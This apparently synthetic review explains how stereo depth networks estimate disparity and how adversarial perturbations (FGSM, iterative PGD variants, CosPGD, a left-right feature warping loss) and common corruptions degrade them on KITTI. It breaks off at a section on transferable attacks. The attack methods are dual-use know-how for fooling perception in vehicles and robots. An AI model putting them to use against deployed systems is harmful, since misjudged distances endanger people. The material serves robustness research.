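# Robustness of Stereo Depth Estimation to Adversarial Attacks and Image Corruptions

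## How stereo networks estimate depth and how their errors are counted

Stereo depth estimation recovers the distance to points in a scene from two images that side-by-side cameras take at the same moment. Because the cameras have slightly different viewpoints, a nearby object shifts more between the images than a distant one. Cars, robots and augmented-reality systems use this shift to measure depth. For about twenty-five years, researchers hand-designed the algorithms that match points between the images. *A Survey on Deep Stereo Matching in the Twenties* (Tosi, Bartolomei and Poggi, 2024) recounts that by the late 2010s, neural networks that learn the whole task from examples had become the dominant method.

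A stereo network is robust if its depth estimates stay close to the truth when something disturbs the images. The disturbance may be an adversarial attack, in which someone computes a change to the pixels to mislead the network, or a corruption that nobody designed, such as sensor noise, motion blur or fog. To understand the measurements in this field, a reader needs to know how the networks turn two images into a depth map and how their errors are usually counted.

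### Depth from disparity

Before any matching starts, software warps the two images so that they look as if they came from cameras with parallel image planes, pointing in exactly the same direction. After this step, called rectification, the match for any pixel of the left image lies on the same row of the right image, and the search shrinks from a whole image to a single line. The horizontal offset between the two matching positions, in pixels, is the disparity. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the conversion from disparity to depth:

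Z = fB/d

Here Z is the depth, f the focal length in pixels, B the baseline (the distance between the two cameras) and d the disparity.

Because depth is inversely proportional to disparity, the same disparity error causes a much larger depth error far from the camera than near it. The cameras used for KITTI, a set of driving benchmarks that many robustness studies use, have a focal length of about 721 pixels and a baseline of about 0.54 m. With these values, a point with a disparity of 40 pixels lies 9.7 m away. If the network underestimates that disparity by 3 pixels, the computed depth becomes 10.5 m, an error of 80 cm. A point with a disparity of 10 pixels lies 39 m away, and the same underestimate moves it to 56 m, an error of 17 m. A 3-pixel overestimate moves that point to 30 m, an error of only 9 m, because depth changes more when disparity is underestimated than when it is overestimated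 by the same amount.

For small disparity errors, the depth error is approximately the disparity error times Z²/(fB), so it grows with the square of the distance. *Intel RealSense Stereoscopic Depth Cameras* (2017) derives this rule by differentiating the depth formula. At 39 m, the rule gives about 12 m for a 3-pixel error, which falls between the two true values. It is inexact here because 3 pixels is a large error when the disparity is 10 pixels. A wider baseline reduces the depth error for distant objects, but *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) points out that it also increases occlusions, the areas that only one camera sees and that therefore have no match in the other image.

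### From an image pair to a disparity map

Most stereo networks work in four stages. First, a convolutional network converts each image into a grid of feature vectors that describe local appearance, using the same weights for both images. Second, the stereo network compares left and right features along each row to build a cost volume, a table that scores how well each left pixel matches each candidate right pixel. These raw scores are unreliable because many patches, such as those on asphalt, look alike. Third, further layers therefore aggregate the scores by combining those of neighbouring pixels and disparities. Finally, a regression stage reduces each pixel's scores to a single disparity.

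Many networks do the regression with an operation called soft argmin. It converts the costs c(d) of all candidate disparities into probabilities with a softmax, which gives low costs high probability, and returns the average disparity under those probabilities:

predicted disparity = Σ d · softmax(−c(d))

The average can take fractional values, and gradients flow through it during training. Averaging also means that a disturbance can shift the depth considerably while the correct match remains by far the best one in the table. Suppose the network puts 90% of the probability on the correct disparity of 10 pixels and 10% on a wrong candidate at 40. The output is 13 pixels, which corresponds to neither surface and, with the camera values above, moves the point from 39 m to 30 m.

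The networks that recur in the robustness literature differ mainly in how they score a match. PSMNet concatenates the feature vector of the left pixel with that of each candidate pixel on the right, an approach that the earlier network GC-Net introduced. The resulting volume has four dimensions (height, width, disparity and feature channel) but contains no similarity scores, so the three-dimensional convolutions that process it have to learn from training data what a good match looks like.

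AANet instead computes a correlation, the inner product of the two feature vectors, which is large when the vectors are alike. This gives one number for each candidate, so the volume can be processed with two-dimensional convolutions, which need less computation. AANet also chooses its sampling points adaptively during aggregation, to avoid mixing scores across the edge between a near object and a far background. According to Tosi and colleagues, networks with three-dimensional convolutions are generally more accurate than those with two-dimensional ones but need much more memory and computation. Wong, Mundhra and Soatto (2020) observed in *Stereopagnosia*, which they describe as the first study of adversarial attacks on stereo networks, that whether a network has an explicit comparison built in also affects how well it withstands attack.

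GWCNet falls between these two designs. It divides the feature channels into groups and computes one correlation per group, so each candidate disparity has several similarity scores instead of one. CFNet fuses several low-resolution cost volumes to capture the broad structure of the scene, then narrows the range of disparities in stages. DeepPruner also narrows the range, but it uses a differentiable form of patch matching to select promising disparities for each pixel and builds a sparse cost volume from those alone. After that step, its architecture broadly resembles PSMNet's.

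STTR uses a transformer instead of the usual cost volume. A transformer is a network built on attention, an operation that computes how strongly each element of a sequence should draw on each of the others. STTR treats each image row as a sequence. Self-attention relates the pixels within a row of one image, cross-attention relates a row of the left image to the same row of the right image, and a uniqueness constraint limits each pixel to a single partner. STTR needs no preset maximum disparity and marks pixels without a partner as occluded.

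RAFT-Stereo correlates every left pixel with every right pixel on the same row. For an image of height H and width W, this yields a table of H × W × W scores. The network starts from a disparity of zero everywhere. A recurrent unit looks up the scores around the current estimate, corrects the estimate, and repeats. This loop replaces the explicit aggregation stage, and a user who needs speed can stop it early. Tosi and colleagues describe many successors that keep this iterative scheme.

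All these networks have had trouble with unfamiliar scenes. Real images with true disparities are scarce, so developers usually train on synthetic ones first. Tosi and colleagues note that the resulting models often perform poorly on real scenes until someone fine-tunes them on real data. Recent models aim at zero-shot use, which means working on kinds of images that were absent from their training. One approach, used in Stereo Anything, is to train on a broad mixture of datasets. Another is to add a monocular depth prior, which is a depth estimate made from one image by a separate network that has learned from large collections of photographs how scenes are usually laid out.

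Many of the top-ranked models now use such priors. In May 2026, the first entry on the leaderboard of KITTI's *Stereo Evaluation 2012* was MonSter++, which uses monocular priors and erred by more than 3 pixels on 0.79% of the non-occluded pixels. MonSter, BridgeDepth and DEFOM-Stereo, whose titles also refer to monocular depth or to depth foundation models, all had errors below 1%. *Are we ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Geiger, Lenz and Urtasun), the paper that introduced KITTI, reported that the best method in April 2012 had an error of 4.72% by the same measure. (KITTI's maintainers corrected the reference data in 2013, which lowered all errors slightly.) All these figures are for clean images, so they don't show whether the progress holds under noise or an attack.

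### Where matching determines depth

A single photograph is compatible with infinitely many scenes, since a small object close by and a large one far away can produce the same image. A network that estimates depth from one image therefore depends on what it learned from other images. Wong and colleagues stress that a stereo pair determines the depth of a point without any learning, under mild conditions. Both cameras must see the point. The surface must look the same from both viewpoints (photometric consistency), as matte surfaces do in steady light. The area around the point must also have enough texture to distinguish it from its neighbours on the same row.

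Much of an ordinary street scene fails one of these conditions. On a blank wall or a cloudless patch of sky, every candidate matches equally well, so the correct match can't be determined from the images. Beside the edge of a parked car, a strip of background is visible to only one camera and has no match in the other image. Glass and polished metal also cause problems because the two cameras may record different reflections at the same point on the surface.

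A stereo network outputs a disparity for every pixel, even where a surface has no texture or only one camera sees it. In those areas it fills in the value from regularities in its training data, such as walls being flat between their edges and whatever is above the rooftops being far away, much as a monocular network does. This suggests that small perturbations should be able to alter the filled-in areas, where the images contain no evidence against a wrong answer, but should have little effect on textured surfaces that both cameras see. Wong and colleagues wrote that it would be surprising if an attack could make a network override the evidence on those surfaces, and they designed their experiments to test this.

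### The datasets

To count errors, researchers need images for which they also have the true disparities, the ground truth. Four datasets supply most of them.

KITTI 2012 consists of 194 training and 195 test pairs of static street scenes. Geiger and colleagues recorded them from a car with two cameras roughly 54 cm apart and took the ground truth from a laser scanner on the same car. KITTI 2015 has 200 training and 200 test scenes and adds moving objects, with ground truth established semi-automatically. FlyingThings3D is a synthetic dataset of about 25,000 stereo frames in which everyday objects such as chairs, tables and cars fly along random paths. It is the largest part of the Scene Flow collection, which is unrelated to KITTI's scene flow benchmark. Spring, also synthetic, contains 6,000 pairs at 1920 × 1080 pixels from an open-source animated film. Its ground truth has twice that resolution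 in each direction to reveal errors on fine detail.

The synthetic datasets have dense ground truth, but KITTI's covers only part of each image. Geiger and colleagues put the average coverage at about half of the pixels, after merging eleven consecutive laser scans. *On the Synergies between Machine Learning and Binocular Stereo for Depth Estimation* (2020) puts it at about a third. The gaps are largely in areas where a network has to fill in the depth. A laser gets no return from the sky, and Geiger and colleagues removed windows and fences by hand because the depth there is ambiguous. An attack that changed the predicted disparity only in the sky would therefore leave the KITTI error unchanged, however large the change.

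KITTI's server scores the test pairs, so anyone who wants to run an attack or score predictions themselves uses training pairs held back for validation. Wong and colleagues held back 40 pairs from KITTI 2015, which is a small sample of streets, although each image contains hundreds of thousands of pixels.

### Counting errors

The end-point error (EPE) is the mean absolute difference, in pixels, between predicted and true disparity. The 1-pixel outlier rate is the share of pixels whose error exceeds 1 pixel. D1, the main metric on KITTI 2015, is the share of pixels whose error exceeds both 3 pixels and 5% of the true disparity. The table uses five invented pixels to show how much the three metrics can differ. Its last column converts each disparity error into metres with the camera values used earlier.

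| Pixel | True disparity | Predicted disparity | Error | Error as share of truth | Over 1 pixel? | D1 outlier? | Depth error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 40.5 | 0.5 px | 1.25% | no | no | 0.1 m |
| B | 10 | 12 | 2 px | 20% | yes | no | 6.5 m |
| C | 100 | 96 | 4 px | 4% | yes | no | 0.2 m |
| D | 40 | 36 | 4 px | 10% | yes | yes | 1.1 m |
| E | 20 | 50 | 30 px | 150% | yes | yes | 11.7 m |

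The EPE of this set is 40.5/5 = 8.1 pixels, the 1-pixel outlier rate is 80% and D1 is 40%. Pixel E contributes 30 of the 40.5 pixels of total error, and without it the EPE would fall to 2.6 pixels. A few very inaccurate predictions can therefore dominate the EPE. D1, by contrast, counts pixel E the same as pixel D, so once an attack has pushed D1 to 100%, it cannot rise any further, however much worse the predictions become.

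A pixel is a D1 outlier only if its error is above both 3 pixels and 5% of the true disparity. Some papers mistakenly write "or" instead of "and", probably because KITTI's *Scene Flow Evaluation 2015* defines correct pixels as those with an error below 3 pixels or below 5%. Using "or" for outliers would add pixels B and C in the example and double D1 to 80%. Since 5% of 60 pixels is 3 pixels, the percentage matters only for disparities above 60 pixels, which with these cameras means objects closer than about 6.5 m. For objects farther away, D1 counts every error above 3 pixels.

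Geiger and colleagues chose 3 pixels as the default threshold for KITTI 2012 because it allows for almost all calibration and laser errors. In metres, this tolerance grows quickly with distance. Žbontar and LeCun, in *Stereo Matching by Training a Convolutional Neural Network to Compare Image Patches* (2015), calculated that 3 pixels on KITTI correspond to 3 cm for an object 2 m from the camera and to 80 cm at 10 m. In the table, pixel B passes even though it places an object 6.5 m too close, while pixel D fails with an error of 1.1 m. A low D1 is therefore weak evidence that a car can judge the distance to something 40 m ahead well enough to brake for it. Pixel thresholds also depend on image size. Halving the width of the images halves every disparity, so a 3-pixel threshold on the smaller images allows errors equivalent to 6 pixels on the originals.

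All three figures can be computed on both clean and perturbed images, using the same ground truth. The difference between the clean error and the error under perturbation is the damage. Some benchmarks instead report a stability score, which compares a model's predictions on clean and perturbed images without using ground truth. A model can therefore score well even if its predictions are wrong on both.

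### Attacks and corruptions

Wong and colleagues define adversarial perturbations as small additive changes to one or both images that an attacker designs for a specific image pair and network, to change the network's output as much as possible. No pixel value may change by more than the perturbation budget, epsilon, on a scale from 0 to 1. The largest budget in their experiments was 0.02, about 5 of the 255 steps of an ordinary 8-bit image. In a white-box attack, the attacker computes the perturbation from the network's weights and gradients, which are not available in a black-box attack.

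Common corruptions are a standard set of fifteen synthetic degradations that researchers first assembled for image classification: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise; defocus, frosted-glass, motion and zoom blur; snow, frost and fog; changes in brightness and contrast; and elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression. Each has five levels of severity. They are not optimised against a model, and no epsilon limits their size, so heavy synthetic fog may change every pixel by far more than any attack is allowed to.

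An attack searches for the worst image within its budget. The resulting error is a lower bound on the worst case, since a better search might find a larger error, and it is little evidence of how often a camera would produce such an image by chance. A corruption benchmark measures average performance over a fixed set of degradations, so its results apply to ordinary use only to the extent that those degradations resemble the ones that occur outdoors.

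*DispBench* (Agnihotri, Ansari and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that tests stereo networks under both adversarial attacks and common corruptions, calls performance under attack "reliability" and performance under corruptions "generalization". The second term can be confusing because most of the stereo literature, including the survey by Tosi and colleagues, uses it for performance on a dataset the network did not train on, typically real streets after synthetic training. A network can generalize well across datasets and still do badly under weather corruptions such as fog. STTR's developers presented it as a model that works across datasets without fine-tuning, but in *DispBench* it had larger errors under the weather corruptions than the older GWCNet and CFNet.

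## Attacks computed with full access to the network

An attacker who has a network's weights can calculate whether making a pixel slightly brighter or darker would raise the disparity error, and roughly by how much. The attacker does this with backpropagation, the same procedure that developers use to train the network, but changes the images to raise the error instead of changing the weights to lower it.

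Let x_L and x_R be the left and right images, y the true disparity map and f the network. Wong and colleagues look for two separate perturbations, v_L and v_R, that make the loss

ℓ(f(x_L + v_L, x_R + v_R), y)

as large as possible within the budget epsilon. The loss ℓ is usually the one that the network trained on, such as smooth L1, which grows in proportion to the disparity error except when the error is very small. Because the perturbations are separate, the same surface point can become brighter in the left image and darker in the right one. The two views of the point can then differ by up to 2ε more than before, which weakens the photometric consistency that matching depends on.

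### One step along the gradient

The simplest solution is the Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM), which Wong and colleagues adapted from image classification. It treats the loss as a linear function of the pixel values near the clean images:

ℓ(x + v) ≈ ℓ(x) + Σ gᵢvᵢ

Here i runs over all colour values in both images, and gᵢ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the i-th value. Each term of the sum can be maximised on its own. If gᵢ is positive, the best choice within the budget is vᵢ = ε, and if gᵢ is negative, it is vᵢ = −ε. This gives

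v_L = ε · sign(g_L), v_R = ε · sign(g_R)

and the loss rises by about ε · Σ|gᵢ|. Every value with a non-zero derivative moves by the whole budget, even if its influence on the error is tiny.

The sum also explains why an optimised perturbation can have a much larger effect than random noise of the same strength. A stereo pair of 256 × 640 pixel images has 983,040 colour values. If all derivatives had the same magnitude g, FGSM would raise the loss by 983,040 · εg. Random changes of +ε or −ε would mostly cancel out, typically raising or lowering the loss by about √983,040 · εg, or 991 · εg. The optimised perturbation would therefore have about a thousand times the effect. Real derivatives are unequal, which reduces the ratio, but many individually harmless changes still add up when they all raise the loss.

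### From one step to many

The linear approximation holds only close to the clean images. After a step of 0.02, many derivatives may have changed sign, and a value that FGSM raised should perhaps have gone down. Iterative FGSM (I-FGSM), which other papers call the Basic Iterative Method (BIM), therefore takes small steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each one:

v⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ = clip(v⁽ⁿ⁾ + α · sign(g⁽ⁿ⁾), −ε, ε)

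The attack starts from v⁽⁰⁾ = 0 and updates both images in the same way. The clip operation keeps the perturbation within the budget. Most implementations also clip the perturbed image to values between 0 and 1.

The formula that Wong and colleagues print omits the term v⁽ⁿ⁾, although their text describes accumulating the steps. Without this term, each step would overwrite the last, and the final perturbation could never be larger than α. The sizes they report show that their code did accumulate the steps. For FGSM on PSMNet at ε = 0.02, they report an L1 norm of 0.0569 for the left image. This is close to 0.06, the total change when three colour channels each move by 0.02, so the norm appears to be a per-pixel average of that total. For I-FGSM with a step size of 0.002, the printed formula would allow a norm of at most 0.006, but they report 0.0213.

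Projected gradient descent (PGD), one of several variants of this basic loop, adds uniform noise between −ε and ε to the clean images before the first step, so it starts from a random point within the budget. Runs from different starting points can end in different perturbations, and the attacker keeps the one that causes the largest error. The random start also solves a problem for attackers who have no ground truth and use the network's clean prediction as y. On the clean images, the error against that prediction is zero, so the gradient of smooth L1 is also zero and FGSM has no direction to step in.

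MI-FGSM adds momentum. It scales each gradient to an L1 norm of 1 and averages it with earlier ones:

m⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ = β · m⁽ⁿ⁾ + (1 − β) · g⁽ⁿ⁾/‖g⁽ⁿ⁾‖₁

The step then follows the sign of m instead of g. With the β of 0.47 that Wong and colleagues chose, the latest gradient has a weight of 53%, the one before it 25% and the one before that 12%, so the average covers only a few steps. The scaling prevents one unusually large gradient from dominating the average. Without momentum, the scaling would make no difference, because the sign of a gradient doesn't depend on its length.

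In all these methods the attacker has to choose the step size α in advance. If the step is too large, the perturbation jumps back and forth across the best values, and if it is too small, the attack ends before using up the budget. Auto-PGD (APGD) starts with large steps and halves them when too few of them raise the loss, then continues from the best perturbation so far.

### Weighting the pixels, and why the weights may not matter for stereo

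PGD and its relatives maximise a sum over all pixels, and a sum can grow because a few terms become enormous. Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper (2023), in *CosPGD*, argue that this wastes effort. In semantic segmentation, where a network assigns each pixel to a class such as road or car, the loss of a misclassified pixel can keep rising although its label is already wrong, while other pixels stay correct. CosPGD therefore multiplies the loss of each pixel by a weight that is high where the prediction still agrees with the truth:

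wᵢ = cos(softmax(pᵢ), softmax(yᵢ))

Here pᵢ and yᵢ are the prediction and the truth at pixel i, each a vector of M numbers, and cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. For class labels, a vector with a 1 for the true class replaces softmax(yᵢ). To push the prediction towards a chosen target, the attacker sets y to the target, changes the weight to 1 − cos, and lowers the loss instead of raising it.

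In segmentation, CosPGD was clearly stronger than PGD and SegPGD, an earlier attack designed for that task. After 100 iterations against the network DeepLabV3, the overlap between predicted and true regions (mean intersection over union) was 6.79% with PGD, 2.69% with SegPGD and almost zero with CosPGD. A weak attack can also give a misleading comparison of networks. After three iterations of SegPGD, the network PSPNet looked more robust than DeepLabV3, but from five iterations on, DeepLabV3 looked more robust, as it had from the start with CosPGD.

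Agnihotri and colleagues also tested optical flow, which estimates how far each pixel moves between two video frames and is the task in their study closest to stereo. They tried to make the flow network RAFT predict no motion anywhere. Even after 40 iterations of PGD, parts of the original prediction were still recognisable, while CosPGD brought the prediction close to the target across nearly the whole image. The two attacks took about the same time.

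The CosPGD paper presents the attack as suitable for disparity estimation too, but its experiments cover segmentation, optical flow and image restoration. Unlike the outputs of those tasks, a disparity map has a single number per pixel, which matters for the attack's formula. The consequence below is an inference from the published formula, not an experimental result.

If M = 1, the softmax has nothing to compare its input with:

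softmax(p) = exp(p)/exp(p) = 1

The softmax of a single disparity value is always 1, whether the disparity is 5 pixels or 150. Both vectors in CosPGD's cosine then consist of the single number 1, so wᵢ = 1 at every pixel, however wrong the prediction, and CosPGD becomes identical to PGD. The targeted version has no gradient at all, because its weight of 1 − cos is zero everywhere. Dropping the softmax wouldn't help, since the cosine between any two positive numbers is also 1.

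Code can avoid this by computing the weights from something other than the final disparity map. Many stereo networks produce a probability for each candidate disparity before averaging the candidates, and comparing these probabilities with the true disparity would give weights that vary from pixel to pixel. Whether CosPGD differs from PGD in a given stereo experiment therefore depends on what the code feeds into the softmax.

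### What the attacks did to three networks

Wong and colleagues attacked the published versions of PSMNet, DeepPruner and AANet on their 40 validation pairs from KITTI 2015. They lacked the computing power to attack full-resolution images, so they shrank them from 376 × 1240 to 256 × 640 pixels (252 × 636 for AANet). The iterative attacks ran for 40 steps. The table gives the resulting D1.

| Network | Clean images | FGSM, ε = 0.002 | FGSM, ε = 0.02 | I-FGSM, ε = 0.02 |
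|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSMNet | 3.27% | 38.11% | 97.33% | 100% |
| DeepPruner | 1.15% | 5.93% | 59.86% | 100% |
| AANet | 1.33% | 4.18% | 42.09% | about 87% |

A change of 0.002, about half of one brightness step in an 8-bit image, made PSMNet's estimates wrong at more than a third of pixels. An ordinary image file can't store a change that small, which exists only in the more precise numbers the network receives. The result therefore shows how sensitive PSMNet is, but an 8-bit camera couldn't produce such an input. The budget of 0.02, about five brightness steps, is large enough for an 8-bit image to store.

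As a control, Wong and colleagues added random noise, either uniform between −ε and ε or Gaussian with a standard deviation of ε/4. The errors of all three networks stayed roughly constant at every budget, so the attacks' damage comes from optimising the perturbation, not from its strength. But even at the largest budget, the Gaussian noise had a standard deviation of only 0.005, little more than one brightness step, so the control doesn't show that the networks are robust to camera noise.

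The iterative attacks did more damage than FGSM with smaller changes. By the L1 norms given above, the I-FGSM perturbation that raised PSMNet's error to 100% was less than 40% as large as FGSM's. Over the iterations, a value whose gradient keeps changing sign ends near where it began, so the attack mainly changes values whose effect is consistent.

This advantage depends on the step size. At ε = 0.02, the step was a tenth of the budget, so a pixel value could change by the full budget after ten steps in the same direction. At the smaller budgets, Wong and colleagues used steps of a fortieth of the budget, because larger steps had worked poorly. With 40 steps of that size, a pixel value changes by the full budget only if its gradient never changes sign. The iterative results for different budgets therefore reflect both the size of the budget and how much of it the attack could use.

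Momentum did not make the attacks stronger. On KITTI 2015, MI-FGSM and I-FGSM had similar effects. Wong and colleagues repeated the experiments on KITTI 2012 with 34 stereo pairs. There, I-FGSM at ε = 0.02 reached 100% on PSMNet and DeepPruner and 86.07% on AANet, while MI-FGSM reached 95.95%, 97.95% and 66.49%, respectively. Momentum is more useful for perturbations that have to work on other networks.

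AANet was the most robust to the iterative attacks on both datasets. Wong and colleagues attribute this to its explicit comparison of left and right features, but the three networks also differ in many other ways. Under the strongest attack, PSMNet and DeepPruner both reach the maximum D1, so the metric can't be used to rank them.

### What shrinking the images does to the threshold

Because the shrunken images were 0.516 times as wide as the originals, the D1 threshold of 3 pixels corresponded to 5.8 pixels at full size. The point at 39 m in the earlier example has a disparity of 10 pixels at full size. If the network underestimated this disparity by the equivalent of 5.8 pixels, the computed depth would be 93 m, which would still not count as an error under D1.

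The threshold therefore makes the damage look smaller than it would in a full-size evaluation of the same depth errors. But the resizing also removes fine texture and shrinks the width more than the height, so a car appears about a quarter narrower than in the original images. Wong and colleagues report that this slightly raised the errors on clean images. Their percentages are suitable for comparing the three networks under these conditions, but not for comparison with the KITTI leaderboard or with attacks on full-size images.

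### Which parts of the scene fail

Small perturbations mainly damaged the depth estimates where the images contain little information about depth. At ε = 0.002, FGSM caused PSMNet to estimate the upper left corner of a street scene as much too close to the camera, but left most of the depth map intact. Wong and colleagues observed the same tendency in sky, foliage and uniformly coloured surfaces. This pattern would be expected if networks fill in such areas from what they learned in training. The D1 error rate does not include the damage in the sky.

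White areas, such as walls and bright sky, took much smaller changes to disturb than areas of other colours. Uniformly black surfaces have just as little texture but needed much larger changes, so missing texture can't be the whole explanation. Wong and colleagues suspect that white pixels produce large activations because they lie at the upper end of the brightness range, so that a small change in a pixel leads to a large change later in the network. They left the numerical analysis to future work.

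The iterative attacks also succeeded on textured surfaces, where the images determine the depth. Wong and colleagues show examples at ε = 0.02. They did not measure textured and untextured areas separately, but two of the networks had a D1 of 100%. This means that the predicted disparity was wrong by more than 3 pixels everywhere ground truth was available, including on the road markings, car bodies and tree trunks that any matching method should be able to handle.

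A change of five brightness steps hardly alters the pattern of a number plate, and a person comparing the two images would still find the corresponding points. A stereo network, however, compares feature vectors instead of pixels. Each vector depends on a large neighbourhood of pixels, so an attack can combine thousands of tiny changes to move the left and right vectors apart until another candidate matches better. If this explanation is right, the weakness lies in the learned features rather than the geometry of stereo vision.

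Cars and pedestrians often remained recognisable in the attacked disparity maps, with the correct shape but at the wrong distance. Wong and colleagues take this as a sign that matching still works on well-textured objects while the filling-in process assigns the wrong depth. The outlines could also survive without any correct matching, because networks learn that depth tends to change at strong image edges, and the perturbation leaves these edges visible.

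An attack can succeed by changing only one image. With FGSM at ε = 0.02, perturbing only the left image raised PSMNet's D1 to 96.98%, almost as high as perturbing both. DeepPruner and AANet were much more robust to this single-image attack. An iterative attack on one image raised D1 above 90% on both PSMNet and DeepPruner. This makes sense because stereo depth estimation depends on agreement between the two images, which a change to either one can destroy.

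Wong and colleagues considered such attacks impractical outside the laboratory, because an attacker would rarely have the network's weights and would have to compute a new perturbation for each pair. On a 2017 graphics card (an Nvidia GTX 1080 Ti), I-FGSM took about 30 seconds per pair and FGSM 0.87 seconds, not counting the time to run the network. Faster hardware shortens this, but the attacker would still have to insert the perturbation between the camera and the network.

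### Attacking the match instead of the output

The attacks described so far maximise the error of the final disparity map and would work in the same way on any network that outputs an image. *Left-right Discrepancy for Adversarial Attack on Stereo Networks* (Wang, Hui and colleagues, 2024) presents an attack designed specifically for stereo. Matching depends on the similarity between the left and right features of each point, and this attack directly reduces that similarity.

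It takes the left features F_L and right features F_R from some layer of the network. Then it shifts the right features by the disparity d, so that each one lies at the position of its partner in the left image:

F_Rw(u, v) = F_R(u − d, v)

(The printed formula has a plus sign, but the accompanying text correctly places the match at u − d.) If the network works well, F_L and F_Rw are nearly alike. The new term in the loss, called the warping loss, measures how far they are from that:

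ℓ_w = 1 − (F_L · F_Rw)/(‖F_L‖ ‖F_Rw‖)

It is 0 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 1 when they are perpendicular. The attack adds ℓ_w, multiplied by a constant, to the ordinary disparity loss and maximises the total with FGSM or I-FGSM. The attacker can use either the ground truth or the network's prediction on the clean images as d.

Wang and colleagues compared this combined loss with the disparity loss alone on AANet, DeepPruner and CREStereo, which refines its estimate repeatedly from coarse to fine. The table lists EPE and D1 on KITTI 2015 for the iterative attacks.

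| Network | Clean images | Disparity loss alone | Combined loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AANet | 0.42 px, 1.11% | 48.36 px, 82.77% | 163.69 px, 99.47% |
| DeepPruner | 0.45 px, 1.13% | 179.13 px, 100% | 179.34 px, 100% |
| CREStereo | 0.61 px, 2.92% | 26.43 px, 82.77% | 84.36 px, 93.68% |

The abstract advertises a gain of 219% over earlier attacks, which is the increase in EPE for CREStereo. The share of wrong pixels on that network rose much less, from 82.77% to 93.68%. Most of the gain therefore came from making wrong pixels more wrong. For AANet the increase in EPE was even larger, at 238%. For DeepPruner there was practically none, probably because both attacks had already pushed the predictions close to the largest disparity that the network can output. (The 82.77% for AANet and CREStereo may be a coincidence or a copying error.)

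With a single attack step, the combined loss raised AANet's EPE to 21.51 pixels, compared with 2.91 for the disparity loss alone. CREStereo's EPE was nearly the same under both losses, at 1.70 pixels with the combined loss and 1.66 with the disparity loss, but its D1 was higher with the combined loss, at 14.33% compared with 7.80%. On DeepPruner, the combined loss produced a higher EPE than the disparity loss but a lower D1, at 51.62% compared with 56.76%.

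When Wang and colleagues used the warping loss without the disparity loss, a single step produced a D1 of at most 27.95% on AANet and 29.34% on DeepPruner, less than the disparity loss produced alone. The warping loss did better only on CREStereo, with a D1 of 18.45%. The large effect on AANet came from combining the two losses, which damages both the matching and the final output.

Of the three layers that Wang and colleagues tried, the one closest to the image gave the highest D1 on all three networks. They suggest that a mismatch in early features carries through to all later layers, and they confirmed that left-right similarity fell throughout the feature extractor. The average similarity dropped by 29% in CREStereo (from 0.759 to 0.539), 21% in DeepPruner and 10% in AANet. However, CREStereo had the smallest errors of the three networks despite the largest drop in similarity, which suggests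 that its later refinement corrects part of the damage.

Wang and colleagues plotted how often each disparity occurred in the predictions. The iterative attack with the combined loss moved the peak to about 180 pixels, which corresponds to a surface 2.2 m away with KITTI's cameras. The attack probably pushes disparity up because overestimates can add much more error than underestimates. If the true disparity is 10 pixels, an underestimate can add at most 10 pixels to the error, while an overestimate can add well over 100.

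A larger disparity error can correspond to a smaller depth error. Moving a point from 10 to 180 pixels of disparity brings it from 39 m to 2.2 m, a depth error of 37 m. Moving it from 10 to 2 pixels places it at 195 m, a depth error of 156 m, but contributes an error of only 8 pixels to the EPE. These attacks mostly produce obstacles that aren't there, so they provide little evidence about how easily an attacker could make a real obstacle seem far away. That might be more dangerous for a car, and would require a different loss.

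Since the warping loss needs only features and a disparity map, the features don't have to come from the network under attack. In a second version, Wang and colleagues computed the perturbation on ResNet-18, an ordinary image classifier, and applied it to the three stereo networks. With features from the earliest of four layers, the perturbation raised the EPE on KITTI 2015 by 121% for AANet, 128% for DeepPruner and 38% for CREStereo. These errors are still small in absolute terms. AANet's EPE rose from 0.42 to about 0.93 pixels and its D1 from 1.11% to about 6.7%, far below the results with full access. Wang and colleagues describe this version as requiring no stereo network, though the attacker still needs a disparity map to align the features, either from the ground truth or from some other method of estimating it.

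Attacks using deeper layers of the classifier were weaker. Early layers in most vision networks detect similar features, such as edges and simple textures, so a perturbation that disturbs them in one network can disturb them in another. Restricting the loss to a random half of the feature channels did not weaken the attack, and it caused slightly larger errors on AANet and DeepPruner. Wang and colleagues attribute this to redundancy, since many channels respond to nearly the same patterns.

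Later work extended the idea to other parts of the network. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) distinguishes attacks on feature extraction, the cost volume, cost aggregation and the final disparity. It carries them out with visible patches instead of faint changes across the whole image.

### The attacks in DispBench

*DispBench* applied four iterative attacks (BIM, PGD, APGD and CosPGD) to CFNet, GWCNet, STTR and a lighter version of STTR. On the KITTI 2015 validation images, all attacks had a budget of 8/255 (0.031), over one and a half times the largest budget that Wong and colleagues used. Each attack ran for 20 iterations with a step size of 0.01.

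The benchmark plots each network's EPE against the number of iterations. The vertical axis is logarithmic, with marks at 1, 10 and 100 pixels, so it is easy to see whether an attack multiplies the error several times over. The figure is much harder to use for ranking attacks or networks whose errors differ by a few per cent.

*DispBench* also offers FGSM, but it multiplies the sign of the gradient by the step size instead of the budget. With a step of 0.01, the single update changes each value by 0.01, which is 32% of the 0.031 (8/255) available. Wong and colleagues would call this FGSM at ε = 0.01. Withstanding it does not show that a network can withstand a one-step attack of 8/255, and comparing it with the iterative attacks would mix the effect of repeated steps with that of a perturbation three times as large. The first step of BIM is identical to this FGSM, but BIM can reach the full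 budget from the fourth of its 20 steps.

The other detail concerns the CosPGD formula in *DispBench*, which compares distributions derived from the predicted and the true disparity. The paper does not state what these distributions range over. If the code applies the softmax to the single disparity value at each pixel, all weights are 1 and the CosPGD curves are a second set of PGD curves, differing only through their random starting points. Close agreement between the two sets would then be no evidence that a network also withstands an attack designed for pixel-wise tasks. Printing the weights during an attack would show whether they vary between pixels.

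## Perturbations that carry over to other networks and other images

An attacker who wants to mislead the stereo system in someone else's car seldom has its network's weights, but can easily get other stereo networks because many developers publish theirs. If a perturbation computed for a public network (the source) also raises the error of the hidden one (the target), it is said to transfer, and the attacker doesn't need the target's weights. Developers can also use transfer to tell whether a perturbation exploits a weakness that several networks share or a peculiarity of one network's weights.

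### From one network to another

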